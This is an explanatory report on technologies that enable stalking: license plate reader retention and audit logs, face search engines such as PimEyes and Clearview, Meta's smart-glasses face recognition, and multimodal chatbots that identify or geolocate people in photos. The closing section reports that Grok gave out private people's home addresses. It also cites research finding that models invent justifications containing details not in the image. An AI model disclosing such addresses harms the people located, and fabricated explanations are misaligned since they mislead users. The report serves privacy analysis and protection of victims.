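Flock has reduced its default retention period from 30 days to seven. If a woman drives past four cameras a day, a single unauthorized search of her plate would return 28 sightings under the new default instead of 120. Someone who became interested in her movements would also be unable to look up where she had been more than a week before.

It would have done much less against the Georgia chief. If all of his roughly 600 lookups fell within the 13 months, he averaged about three every two days, and hardly any sighting would have expired before his next search. How long the system keeps its data also makes no difference to alerts.

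The change may also affect fewer agencies than readers of the announcement would expect, because the default applies only to new law enforcement customers, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers*. Existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them, and agencies can store data for up to a year with approval from an elected official or governing body.

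Flock is also adding an "Evidence Mode" that preserves data for active investigations beyond the seven days. The ACLU, which recommends keeping data for no more than 48 hours, considers the shorter default a possible improvement. But it warns that Evidence Mode could make things worse if it saves everything an officer searches instead of only what is relevant to a case. An officer who enters a false case number to justify searching for a victim might then also keep the victim's records longer.

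### Whether the logs catch abusers

Langley argues that Flock has exposed police misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden, telling the Washington Post that the company "actually found cops that abused their power." Some evidence supports this. The police department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the audit feature flagged their searches, and the Savannah department, which fired six employees in August, learned of the misuse the same way.

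The ACLU replies that these arrests don't show how well the tool works, because nobody knows how many officers misuse the system. The tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. If the 100 people in the Post's September count were 95% of the total, about five others would have escaped notice, compared with about 1,900 if they were 5%.

An independent evaluator could narrow that range by comparing a random sample of searches with their case files. Mandatory case numbers should make this easier. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project has advised departments not to replace human audits with the tool until there is evidence that it works. Flock has not published an independent evaluation.

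Cases since August fit both views. ABC News' *5 Indianapolis police officers charged with misusing license plate readers* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the five on September 23, after their department identified possible misuse. One officer allegedly searched for a woman's plate more than 170 times in three months and left a note on her car. He also allegedly searched for other women he had met at a workout class and at work. In Greenfield, Indiana, a deputy faces more than 400 felony charges over an alleged 6,000 searches. *When the Watchers Get Watched* (2026), published in December by the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reports charges against two more officers in southern Illinois.

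More charges could mean that audits are working, that journalists are looking harder, or that misuse is more common than previously thought. The cases are concentrated in Georgia, where Christopher Ingraham, a reporter for the Institute for Justice, believes Flock first introduced its audit tool, according to The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*. If he is right, other states may see similar numbers once their departments turn the tool on, but the deadline for that is the end of December 2026, so it is too early to know.

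### The case for warrants

All of Flock's safeguards let the police decide whether to search. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants a judge to decide. Its *Too Little Too Late Flock Admits Their Technology Needs Reforms* (2026) argues that officers should at least need a warrant to search historical records for a specific vehicle. Langley had said that groups like EFF were right to want searches to require an active case number, and EFF responded that its position had long been stricter. It also points out that nothing prevents Flock from reversing its changes if police departments move to a competitor.

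A warrant requirement would address the problem of a chief auditing his own searches, because a judge outside the department would have to approve them. An officer who wanted to follow his ex-wife would have to invent a crime and lie to the judge, which is riskier than typing a false reason into a form. The Institute for Justice also favors warrants, arguing that audits catch some offenders only after they have done harm.

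Police and their supporters object to requiring warrants mainly because of the delay. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, told the Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly and that a warrant could slow their response to an immediate threat. Police credit the cameras with finding missing children and stolen cars, and Flock says they help solve a million crimes a year. Flock also says it isn't "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant".

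The delay is a serious objection when a kidnapping is in progress, but a much weaker one when police want to search last week's movements. Lawmakers could allow emergency searches and require a judge to review them afterward. They would also have to decide what to do about hot lists, since EFF's proposal covers historical records and a stalker may care more about where the victim is now.

A warrant requirement might not stop many searches if the software still accepted them without a warrant. Department rules already prohibit personal lookups, and the officers in these cases allegedly ignored them. The requirement would work as a barrier only if the software blocked each search until someone other than the officer confirmed that a judge had approved it. States would also need a penalty for violations, or a sheriff who ignored the requirement could leave office without charges, as the one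 in Idaho did.

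## Face search engines and doxxing

A face search engine takes a photo of a face and returns web pages that appear to show the same face. Anyone who pays a monthly fee can use PimEyes, the best-known of these services, whereas the officers who stalked women with plate readers needed a police login. PimEyes can help a stalker learn a stranger's name, which matching bodies or walks across cameras cannot do. It can also help him find someone who has moved away, if a new photo of her appears online. The best-documented uses so far are doxxing and tests by journalists.

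### How a match leads to a name

Two programmers in Poland founded PimEyes in 2017, according to Michigan Public (2023). The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022) describes how a search works. The user uploads a photo, checks a box to accept the terms of service, and within seconds sees a grid of similar faces with links to the pages where they appear. At the time, the service cost $29.99 a month.

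Face search engines differ from re-ID mainly in that they search a gallery of photos from the public web and link each photo to the page it came from. That page may be a staff directory, a wedding album or a local news story, and it often names the person.

Tor Ekeland Law, a firm representing Clearview AI, which sells a face search tool to police, told members of Congress that Clearview's results contain links but no names, and that investigators identify the person by following the links. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator's claims of enabling ICE doxing* reports that PimEyes's chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, likewise stresses that its results are links to public pages and "not identities". That describes the software accurately, but opening one of those links may reveal the person's name.

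PimEyes says it doesn't index private pages or pages that require a login, but someone who keeps her accounts private may still appear in photos that an employer, a sports club or a friend has published. A former partner's old photos of her could also still work as queries. In a 2026 talk, NIST's Grother showed two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but ones from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match.

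### Accuracy on good photos and candid ones

Face recognition is very accurate on good photos. In NIST's July 2024 results, a system from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The system was set to allow a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, reports that its newest system ranked first in NIST's test on a database of 12 million people, and that it made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than the company's 2025 entry.

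Candid photos are harder to match than posed ones. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates mostly to excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and reported lower accuracy on webcam images and uncontrolled "wild" photos. Systems have since become much better with awkward angles. ROC, a face recognition company, said in 2025 that several algorithms ranked the right person first about 95% of the time when matching a profile mugshot to a frontal one in a database of 1.6 million.

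*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) measured progress on video of people who were moving and often not facing the camera. The table compares the share of people that the best system missed in 2015 and 2024. Each test allowed a fixed number of false matches, shown in the last column. That number varies between rows, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Footage | People in the gallery | Missed in 2015 | Missed in 2024 | False matches allowed |
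|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% | 1 |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% | 1 |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% | 10 |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% | 10 |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% | 200 |
| News video | 935 | 62% | 20% | 100 |

The news video is the closest to the images a face search engine handles, because the gallery photos were uncontrolled too. It showed celebrities, often with their heads turned far to one side. The best system still missed one in five of them, even with a gallery of fewer than a thousand people.

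A web search engine may hold dozens of photos of the same person and has to match only one to find that person, an advantage this test doesn't capture. According to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*, New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill said a Clearview search of her own face returned 160 photos, including some she hadn't known were online.

### False matches among billions of photos

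A larger gallery is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more people who look like her. If a system compares the query with every photo separately, false matches grow in proportion to the gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test whose threshold gives a false match in 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the gallery. This implies a false match rate of about 6.3 in 100 million comparisons. Clearview's database had more than 3 billion images in 2021, according to BuzzFeed News. Against 3 billion photos of similar women, the same threshold would return about 190 wrong faces per search.

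The real number should be lower, because most people on the web look nothing like any given woman. NIST also notes that some search methods keep the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows.

NIST finds that false matches are also generally more common among women and among Asian and African faces, though algorithms differ widely. One algorithm's implied false match rate was about 60 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women, while another's was about four times higher. Someone trying to identify a stranger from a blurry video may pick the wrong woman, who could then receive the harassment meant for someone else.

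Many searches fail because the gallery has no photo of the person. In an old set of answers for police, Clearview AI warned that its claimed accuracy of 98.6% did not mean 98.6% of searches would find a match. The actual share was 30% to 60%, and the company expected it to reach 80% by the end of 2019.

### A TikTok account that named strangers

In September 2023, 404 Media reported that a TikTok user had allegedly used PimEyes to identify people in viral videos and then published their personal information in new videos. TikTok declined to remove the account and said the account had not broken its rules, according to a summary by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, *Social account uses facial recognition to dox other users* (2023).

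The following month, Michigan Public reported that videos about identifying strangers this way had drawn many millions of views. One showed how to find the name of a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert. TikTok's guidelines banned content with personal information that could lead to stalking or identity theft, but the video was still up.

The person who made that video may have wanted only to entertain viewers, but once the video named the cameraman, anyone watching could look him up without PimEyes. A rule that depends on whether information "could lead to stalking" is hard to apply to a name, which seems harmless until someone connects it to an address. TikTok could instead have banned videos that name private people without their consent. That rule would need exceptions for news, but it would be easier to enforce than a ban on searching, because TikTok can see what its users publish but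 not what they search for on other sites.

### Finding a partner's dating profile

Websites that promise to reveal whether a partner is on a dating app are the case closest to ordinary stalking. In October 2025, 404 Media tested two of them on consenting people. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition turns dating apps into a new surveillance front*, reporters found real Tinder profiles using a selfie and a few details, such as a first name and city. One search also produced a map of the right Los Angeles neighborhood, and another correctly placed a person in part of Brooklyn.

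These successes show that the sites can work, but Biometric Update's account doesn't give the number of failed searches. It reports that nobody has independently verified the sites' claim to show when a profile was last active. The maps did not give precise coordinates.

A jealous or abusive partner usually has everything the test required. If the woman has left him, a correct neighborhood could narrow his search from a city to one district. She could delete her profile to avoid him, but she would have to give up online dating. A privacy technologist told 404 Media that such sites were "perfect stalking tools".

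Tinder said it had no relationship with the two companies and that collecting data from its profiles broke its rules, yet the sites stayed online. Biometric Update cites *Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (2024), which found that six of 15 dating apps themselves leaked enough data to work out users' exact positions under some conditions.

### The dispute over immigration officers

In 2025, face search became part of a political argument about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers often wear masks. The activist Dominick Skinner runs the ICE List, which publishes officers' names and photos. In a letter to PimEyes that September, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) cited a Politico report that his group had used the service to identify at least 20 officers. Skinner had said the technology could identify a masked officer if at least 35% of the face was visible.

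Gobronidze replied that PimEyes does not reveal hidden parts of a face and that its accuracy usually falls when something covers much of the face. Both accounts could be partly true, because Blackburn's letter also mentioned generative AI, and someone could use other software to fill in the covered part before searching. The filled-in part would be a guess, though, so the search could lead to an unrelated person. Biometric Update could not find a publicly documented and independently verified case in which PimEyes had identified an officer in this way.

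The ICE List does not publish addresses, but Skinner acknowledged that a name is enough to find more personal information. Blackburn has proposed a bill that would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Activists call their work accountability journalism, and the ACLU and other critics warn that the bill could discourage reporting and public oversight. This dispute is about public officials doing their jobs, so a rule designed for them may not suit a private individual whose former partner is looking for her.

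### How strong the evidence of stalking is

None of these reports describes a stalking prosecution. The AI Incident Database's entry on PimEyes, *Incident 109*, says critics feared people would use the service to stalk women. The entry relies on a single Washington Post article from 2021 and documents no case of this happening.

Police staff have used face search to look up people they knew, which is misuse or close to it. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) reports that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 American agencies had run Clearview searches, often without public oversight. Some searched for friends and family, and agency leaders often didn't know their staff were using the tool. A search for a relative could be a test or curiosity, so it is much weaker evidence of stalking than an officer looking up his former girlfriend's car hundreds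 of times.

PimEyes also has no public log like the ones that exposed some plate-reader cases. If a stranger turns up at a woman's home, his visits and messages may be enough to convict him, and investigators may never ask how he learned her name. The few known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often stalkers use face search.

### Clearview's InquiryIQ prototype

In September 2026, WIRED reported that Clearview was testing an AI tool called InquiryIQ. After a face search finds a match, the tool uses information from the search to look online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates (Lacsina, *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes the tool as extending a face search into automated research on someone's background.

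InquiryIQ is a prototype, and Clearview says it has not released the tool for police use. The company sells its existing search to police, government and public defenders but not directly to the public. It placed restrictions on selling to private companies after lawsuits under an Illinois law on biometric data.

Clearview calls the tool an "analyst assistant" and says people would have to verify what it finds. It also argues that automation could leave clearer records of how investigators found their information. Such records would help an auditor, as they did with plate readers, if the auditor were independent of the investigator.

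Critics worry that the tool would remove the time and effort that now limit this kind of research. An officer curious about a woman he had seen once might not spend an evening following links, but he might run a search that took a minute. The AI could also combine two people with the same name into one convincing profile. An ordinary stalker cannot buy the prototype, so in his case it matters mainly as a sign of what other tools may soon do.

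### PimEyes's defense and its rules

PimEyes presents face search as a way to protect privacy by helping people find photos of themselves that others have posted or misused. Someone whose former partner has published intimate pictures of her may have no other practical way to find them all. Gobronidze also says the service has helped locate trafficking victims and document war crimes in Ukraine. He argues that PimEyes only points to pages that are already public, and says European Union and British regulators have examined it without finding violations.

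Critics reply that the danger comes from finding and gathering those pages. In a second letter, Blackburn wrote that PimEyes "discovers, recovers, concentrates, and links information once scattered". A photo on page 40 of a sports club's website is public, but a stalker would be unlikely to find it without such a tool.

The self-search defense also justifies a narrower service than the one PimEyes offers. PimEyes's terms prohibit searching for other people, yet in 2022 the New York Times was able to search for a dozen of its journalists. One of Gobronidze's examples, finding trafficking victims, appears to conflict with that rule because it involves searching for someone else.

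PimEyes says it looks for signs of misuse, such as automated searches, coordinated activity and attempts to get around the self-search rule. Between January 1 and November 1, 2025, it reported 14,424 enforcement actions, including 6,998 blocked accounts and 7,414 searches stopped as they happened. The company detected 99.92% of the cases itself, and about 12 came from outside reports.

The high share may mostly reflect how rarely victims learn that someone has searched for them. PimEyes did not say how many forbidden searches it missed, so the share it catches can't be calculated from its figures. The figures are also a poor measure of stalking, because PimEyes can't easily distinguish a man who uploads one photo of one woman from a woman searching for herself. The company does not record whether it suspended a user for targeting a particular kind of person.

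PimEyes also says it filters searches for children. The enforcement figures do not list these searches separately, and Biometric Update describes no independent test of the filter. If the filter judges age from the photo, it probably makes most of its mistakes with older teenagers, whom a stalker might also target.

Blackburn's strongest criticism is that a woman must send PimEyes a selfie and a redacted government ID to remove herself from the results, but when Blackburn wrote, a stalker could search for her without any proof of identity. PimEyes could require a live selfie from every user and reject queries that show a different face. That would stop most searches for other people, including those by journalists, but still let people check for misuse of their own photos.

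Such checks would leave the company with more sensitive data to protect, and that data could be exposed. In 2026, security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than 9 million image files from ClarityCheck, a people-search service, exposed online, including photos of children, according to The Next Web's *A "private and secure" face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*. The service requires users to confirm that they have permission to upload each photo, but Fowler was extremely skeptical that users had this permission, as 9to5Mac's *ClarityCheck people-finder left millions of face photos exposed, likely without their knowledge* reports. ClarityCheck says it doesn't use facial recognition, although it advertises that it can "identify anyone in a photo", according to Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (2026).

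### Opt-outs and alerts

Opting out of PimEyes can hide a person from its results, but it does not delete the original pages or affect other face search engines. People also have to know that the service exists before they can opt out. Those who appear in someone else's viral video have little reason to opt out beforehand, and by the time they hear about PimEyes, someone may already have published their names. A woman who has fled an abusive partner is more likely to benefit, especially if a support worker tells her to opt out before he starts looking for her.

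She may also need to act before he sets up an alert. PimEyes sells alerts that tell users when a similar face appears on a new page, and Blackburn warned that a stalker could receive them. An alert could reveal where she has moved if the new page belongs to an employer in another city, although Gobronidze says the alerts contain no location data. Alerts also help victims of image abuse learn quickly that someone has reposted their pictures, so PimEyes would do better to limit alerts to users who have proved the face is theirs than to stop offering them.

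### How data brokers turn a name into an address

A stalker who has found a name may still need an address. Data brokers collect personal details from public records, marketing lists and other sources and sell them. Some run people-search sites that offer current and past addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives. Gobronidze argues that even without PimEyes, someone with a photo could still use brokers, social media and public archives to identify the person in it. He is right that much of the danger comes from this information, but a broker search usually starts from a name, phone number or address, and a face search can supply the missing name.

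A stalker trying to get from a woman's photo to her address can fail at each step. Suppose a face search finds the right person 60% of the time, which is the top of Clearview's old range. If we assume that the linked page gives her full name in half of those cases, and that a data broker has the current address for 70% of those names, his chance of finding her address is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. A common name would lower it, though details on the page, such as her city or employer, could help him choose between several women with the same name.

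A former partner already knows her name and can start with the broker, where his chance of success in this example is 70%. Most stalking victims know their stalker, so removing addresses from brokers' databases would probably protect more people than restricting face search. It would also help someone already named in a viral video, for whom blocking further face searches would come too late.

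## Smart glasses that can recognize faces

Smart glasses fit a camera and often an AI assistant into an ordinary-looking frame. With face recognition added, a stalker could learn a woman's name while looking at her, without taking out a phone or uploading a photo later. Two students demonstrated this in 2024 using Meta's glasses. Meta then developed its own system and put the code on millions of phones, but never switched it on for customers.

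### I-XRAY

In the autumn of 2024, Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio released a video of I-XRAY, a system that combined Ray-Ban Meta glasses with PimEyes and other tools. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the system automatically used a person's face to find their name, phone number and home address. The students built it in four days, according to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation.

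In one scene described in the Harvard Crimson (Henkel and Kremer, 2024), Ardayfio greets a woman at a subway station by name and suggests that they met through a local charity. She smiles, agrees and gets up to talk to him, although they have never met. He could have found the same facts by searching at home, but the glasses let him use that information immediately to win a stranger's trust.

The video shows only the encounters the students chose to publish, and the system's success rate is not well documented. If each attempt had the same 21% chance of success as in the earlier data broker example, a man who looked at 20 strangers on a train would get about four addresses, which is enough if he doesn't care whose they are. A man fixated on one woman would probably fail on his first attempt, but he could try again with a better view of her face.

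The students called the project a "public awareness campaign". They did not release the code but published advice on opting out of the databases it used, according to Harvard's Library Innovation Lab. Withholding the code made I-XRAY harder to copy, but the glasses and the face search were already on sale, so opting out probably protects people more.

### NameTag

Meta's Facebook once recognized faces in users' photos. In 2021, after a $650 million settlement in Illinois, Meta announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion face templates (stored embeddings of faces), according to Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*.

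In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its glasses, possibly within the year. The feature would let wearers identify people and ask Meta's assistant about them. The Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a reprint of that report, quotes an internal document from May 2025. In it, Meta staff acknowledged "safety and privacy risks" and planned to release the feature first at a conference for blind people, but that release did not happen. They also wanted to launch during a "dynamic political environment", when the groups they expected to object would be busy with other matters. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, asked federal and state regulators to block the feature. In April, 75 organizations signed a letter calling on Meta to abandon the feature.

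On June 4, WIRED reported that much of the system had been in Meta AI, the glasses' companion app, since January. The app was on more than 50 million phones. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* lists three models, which detected faces, cropped them and turned them into embeddings. The app would compare each embedding with a database on the phone and display an alert if it recognized someone. EFF examined the code and confirmed the findings. Next Reality adds that an outside researcher got the software to recognize a test face, so it worked at least in a basic form, but ordinary users never had access to it.

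Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day. According to The Next Web's headline, Meta denied that the timing was related, but the article reports only that Meta did not answer WIRED's questions about why it removed the code.

Meta's public statements are hard to reconcile. Its spokesman Andy Stone first wrote that "the feature does not exist", then called it "purely exploratory" after the removal. The company also told WIRED that "Nothing has shipped to consumers", according to Futurism. Meta had shipped the code, though not as a usable feature.

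WIRED later found that Meta had licensed face recognition from ROC (Rank One), which has many government and military customers. According to The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor*, the license allowed up to 10 million face templates and sat unused in the app alongside Meta's own system. Biometric Update reports that the license also covered liveness detection, which checks whether a face belongs to a live person.

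Nobody knows 10 million people, so the number could reflect a plan to recognize strangers, or it could just be a standard contract size. According to Next Reality, each of Meta's own embeddings is 2,048 numbers long. At four bytes per number, 10 million embeddings would take up about 82 gigabytes, more than most people could spare on a phone, though ROC's templates may be much smaller.

In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was considering face recognition for the glasses, according to Social Media Today. A month earlier, he had called WIRED's report "incredibly misleading". Meta has not announced a launch since. Its current prototype-testing policy prohibits using test footage for face recognition, but Meta has not permanently committed to keeping the feature out of its glasses.

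### Whose faces are in the gallery

The danger to strangers depends mainly on which faces the glasses can match. Bosworth described an encrypted gallery, stored on the device, of people the wearer has met in person while wearing the glasses. The New York Times reported two broader options: the wearer's connections on Meta's platforms, and anyone with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Its sources said the feature would not identify everyone the wearer encountered. I-XRAY searched the public web for matches.

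| Gallery | Someone who wants a stranger's name | A former partner |
|---|---|---|
| People the wearer has saved | Little help | Recognizes her if he saved her face earlier |
| The wearer's connections | Little help | Recognizes her until she disconnects from him |
| Public accounts on Meta's platforms | Names people who have one | May find an account she opened under a new name |
| The public web | Names many people with photos online | May find her new employer or town |

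A small gallery also produces fewer mistakes. At the false match rate in the earlier NIST example, about 6.3 in 100 million, glasses with 1,000 saved faces would wrongly match about 1 in 16,000 similar-looking strangers to at least one of those faces. With 10 million saved faces, they would wrongly match nearly half of such strangers. Blurry pictures taken while walking would probably raise both error rates.

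Bosworth's version would therefore protect strangers fairly well, but it would do less for most victims, who know their stalker. A former partner may have saved the victim's face while they were together. He will usually recognize her without help if she walks past him, so an alert matters more in a crowd, where he might miss her.

Face recognition would also matter more if the camera ran all day. Meta is working on glasses, known internally as "super sensing", that would continually run cameras and sensors to keep a record of the wearer's day. With face recognition, that record could include every time a particular woman came into view.

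Wearers might also be able to save the faces of people who have not agreed to it. In one of Bosworth's examples, the wearer tells the glasses to remember the person in front of him. Unless the glasses require that person's consent, a man could save the face of a woman he sees on the same train every morning.

### Unknown faces and consent

NameTag would have cropped the faces it did not recognize and stored them for later processing. If the wearer learned a woman's name months afterward, the app could in principle connect it to earlier sightings of her. Any times and places stored with the pictures would then reveal her routine. Meta did not tell WIRED how long the app would keep these images or whether they would reach the company's servers. Deleting each unmatched face immediately would avoid the problem, and the glasses could still tell a blind person which friends were in the room.

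Keeping the database on the phone protects it from a breach of Meta's servers but doesn't protect people from the wearer. It may also mean there is no central log of searches, like those that helped expose police misuse of plate readers.

A stricter design would save a person's face only after she approved the request on her own phone, and would let her withdraw approval at any time. A blind user's friends would need to approve only once. But an abusive partner could pressure a woman into approving, and might notice if she withdrew. If approvals expired every few months unless renewed, she could end hers less noticeably by letting it lapse.

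Passers-by could not give this kind of consent, because the glasses have to analyze a face to check whether it is in the gallery. Some biometric privacy laws may require consent even for that analysis.

### The case for the feature

A blind person often has to wait for someone to speak to know who is in a room. Bosworth says blind people most often ask Meta for a way to know "who's in the room with me?" He reports a similar request from a group for veterans with brain injuries, who may struggle to remember how they know someone. Face recognition could also help people with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, who can see a face clearly but not recognize it.

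Some of this support comes from outside Meta. Mike Buckley, who runs the accessibility company Be My Eyes, told the New York Times that he had discussed such glasses with Meta for a year and called them "so important and powerful" for people with little or no sight. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, said he would support offering them at the group's conference.

These are good reasons to build a system that recognizes friends and colleagues who have agreed to it. They don't justify matching strangers against public Instagram accounts, and Bosworth himself says that blind people are not asking for a central database of faces. But he also wants the feature for sighted people who forget names at parties. Many more people would then have it, for a much smaller benefit. EssilorLuxottica, Meta's manufacturing partner, sold more than 7 million of the glasses in 2025.

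### What domestic abuse charities have seen

The British charities Refuge and Women's Aid warned in The Independent's *Meta's plans for AI facial recognition smart glasses* that abusers would exploit the feature. Emma Pickering of Refuge called it a "direct and serious risk" to survivors because it could help abusers locate and track them. A pair of glasses can recognize only people in front of it, so it would be a poor way to search a city for someone who has moved. Pickering also worried that wearers could learn about any woman they see in public. That concern is stronger if the gallery of faces the glasses match against includes strangers.

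Referrals to Refuge's technology abuse team rose from 512 in 2024 to 829 in 2025. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports a more recent rise of 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. These referrals cover every kind of technology, so they don't show how often abusers use glasses. Refuge says it is seeing more abusers use smart glasses to record survivors secretly, but gives no number. It also describes an abuser who, without face recognition, traced a woman to emergency accommodation through cloud accounts linked to a smartwatch she had left behind.

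Secret filming is also the main complaint about strangers who wear the glasses. *Why smart glasses threaten privacy of women and children* (Hummel, 2026) describes online videos of people who say they did not know someone was filming them. Weeks after Meta banned harassment filmed on its glasses, an investigation found hundreds of such videos still online, according to The Next Web's *A $2 sticker defeats the one feature holding Meta’s ‘pervert glasses’ together*.

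Some accounts of misuse rest only on social media posts. A video can prove that someone filmed a woman, but viewers may be unable to tell whether the encounter was staged. Claims that the wearer identified her are harder to check, because only he knows what information he received. Demonstrations such as I-XRAY have shown that smart glasses can be used to identify strangers, but there is no well-documented case of someone using them to recognize a stranger's face and then stalk that person.

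### Recording lights

A small white light on the frame of Meta's glasses blinks while the wearer takes a photo or video. It has no off switch, and in the second generation and later, the camera stops working if the glasses detect something blocking the light, according to Meta (2026). In July 2026, Meta extended this to lights that someone has tampered with or destroyed.

Later that month, a reporter tested cheap stickers sold as privacy accessories. In Engadget's *A $2 sticker let me bypass the Meta Glasses' anti-creep feature*, she found that one made the light undetectable outdoors without triggering a warning. Meta responded that it was looking for better ways to detect such products. In August, it released an update that checks the light throughout a recording instead of only at the start. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, argues that such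 updates have a built-in limit because the check runs on glasses that the wearer controls. Kuo contrasts this with an Apple patent application in which separate, secure hardware confirms that a recording signal played.

Even a recording light that nobody can cover may not warn people about face recognition. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the light signals photos, videos and streaming but stays off when the wearer uses the camera for AI features, except on first-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked too often, and says it protects bystanders during AI use by, for example, removing key identifying information.

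That policy is reasonable for translating a menu, but face recognition needs identifying information. If Meta treated face recognition like its other AI features, a man could identify a woman with the light off, without needing a sticker to cover it. Meta could require the light for face recognition, though the New York Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg has questioned whether the "super sensing" glasses should use the light at all. Biometric Update cites a Financial Times report that a prototype could take photos every few seconds, potentially without the light.

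If the recording light comes on, bystanders can't tell whether the wearer is filming a friend or searching for the name of someone behind the friend. By the time a bystander notices the light and turns away, the camera may already have a usable picture of her face.

New York's court system has simply banned camera glasses from more than 1,240 courthouses, Kuo reports. Guards can enforce the ban by checking people at the door, which would be impossible on a street.

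### Apps that detect nearby glasses

Nearby Glasses, an Android app by the sociologist Yves Jeanrenaud, scans for Bluetooth signals from devices made by smart glasses companies and alerts the user when it detects one. He made it after reading about people who filmed others without consent, according to 404 Media's *This App Warns You if Someone Is Wearing Smart Glasses Nearby*. At its default setting, it detects devices up to about 10 to 15 meters away outdoors and 3 to 10 meters away indoors, according to Help Net Security's *Android app uses Bluetooth signals to detect nearby smart glasses*.

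The signal identifies only the manufacturer, so a virtual reality headset from the same company can also trigger an alert. The app also can't tell whether the camera is on or who is wearing the glasses. A woman afraid of a former partner might get an alert on every train without learning whether he is there. Getting no alert doesn't mean she is safe, because he could be using a phone or glasses from a company the app doesn't check for. Jeanrenaud told 404 Media that he doesn't want people "to feel falsely secure", Gizmodo reports.

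The alerts are more useful in a changing room or a women's shelter, where few devices are in range and nobody should be wearing camera glasses.

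## Chatbots that name people or locate photographs

Smart glasses need extra software to recognize a face, but anyone with a phone can show a photo to a chatbot and ask who is in it or where it was taken. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on general-purpose models that accept images as well as text. In recent tests on everyday photos, the best of these models located between a sixth and a quarter of the photos to within about a kilometer. A model with web search can also gather scattered facts about a named person, and in late 2025 Grok was giving out the home addresses of private individuals.

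### How a model works out who and where

A general-purpose model turns the image into embeddings, processes them together with the user's question, and answers from what it learned in training. Unlike PimEyes, it has no gallery of faces to search. Celebrities appear in training data many times with their names attached, so a model can learn their faces. The data probably includes too few photos of a private person for the model to name her from her face alone, though it could still read her name from a badge or a caption.

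Locating a photo is easier because the model doesn't need to have seen the exact place before. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro first picks out text, buildings, vehicles, plants and terrain, and can later check a likely area against Google Maps and Street View. Each clue rules out some locations. In an example from *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), short roadside posts with a reflector and a black cap point to Austria or the former Yugoslavia. A sign in Croatian would then make Austria unlikely.

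*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorted the clues that three models relied on into 102 categories. The most common included regional style, architecture, vegetation, lighting, license plates and street signs. Deleting the GPS coordinates that a phone stores with a photo therefore doesn't hide the location.

The models' explanations are less reliable than their guesses. Talreja and colleagues found that models tend to reach a conclusion too quickly and then generate a justification for it, sometimes with details that aren't in the picture. A user who doesn't know the area may find it hard to tell a good guess from a bad one.

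### Five hundred photos from California

Luo and colleagues took 500 iPhone photos in six parts of California. They staged selfies and other everyday scenes, in public places and at private homes, to resemble what people post on social media. They then asked 13 models for each photo's address and compared the results with those of 268 people who had little or no experience of locating photos.

The table shows some of the results. The last column covers all photos, including those for which the model gave no answer. Its 564-meter limit comes from California's privacy law, which treats a location known to within that distance as sensitive.

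| Model | Photos answered with an address | Median error of those answers | Within 564 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 15.6% | 3.4 km | 4.9% |

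GPT-4o had the smallest median error, but it gave locations for only about one photo in eight, probably the easiest ones. The share of photos located to within 564 meters is a fairer comparison, and for the two best models it was about three times as high as for the non-experts.

Most answers were still too vague to lead anyone to a house. A circle with a radius of 4.4 kilometers covers about 60 square kilometers, which in a city can hold hundreds of thousands of people. Accuracy within 564 meters was also about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for portraits in public places, and lower still when a picture showed both a home and an identifiable person.

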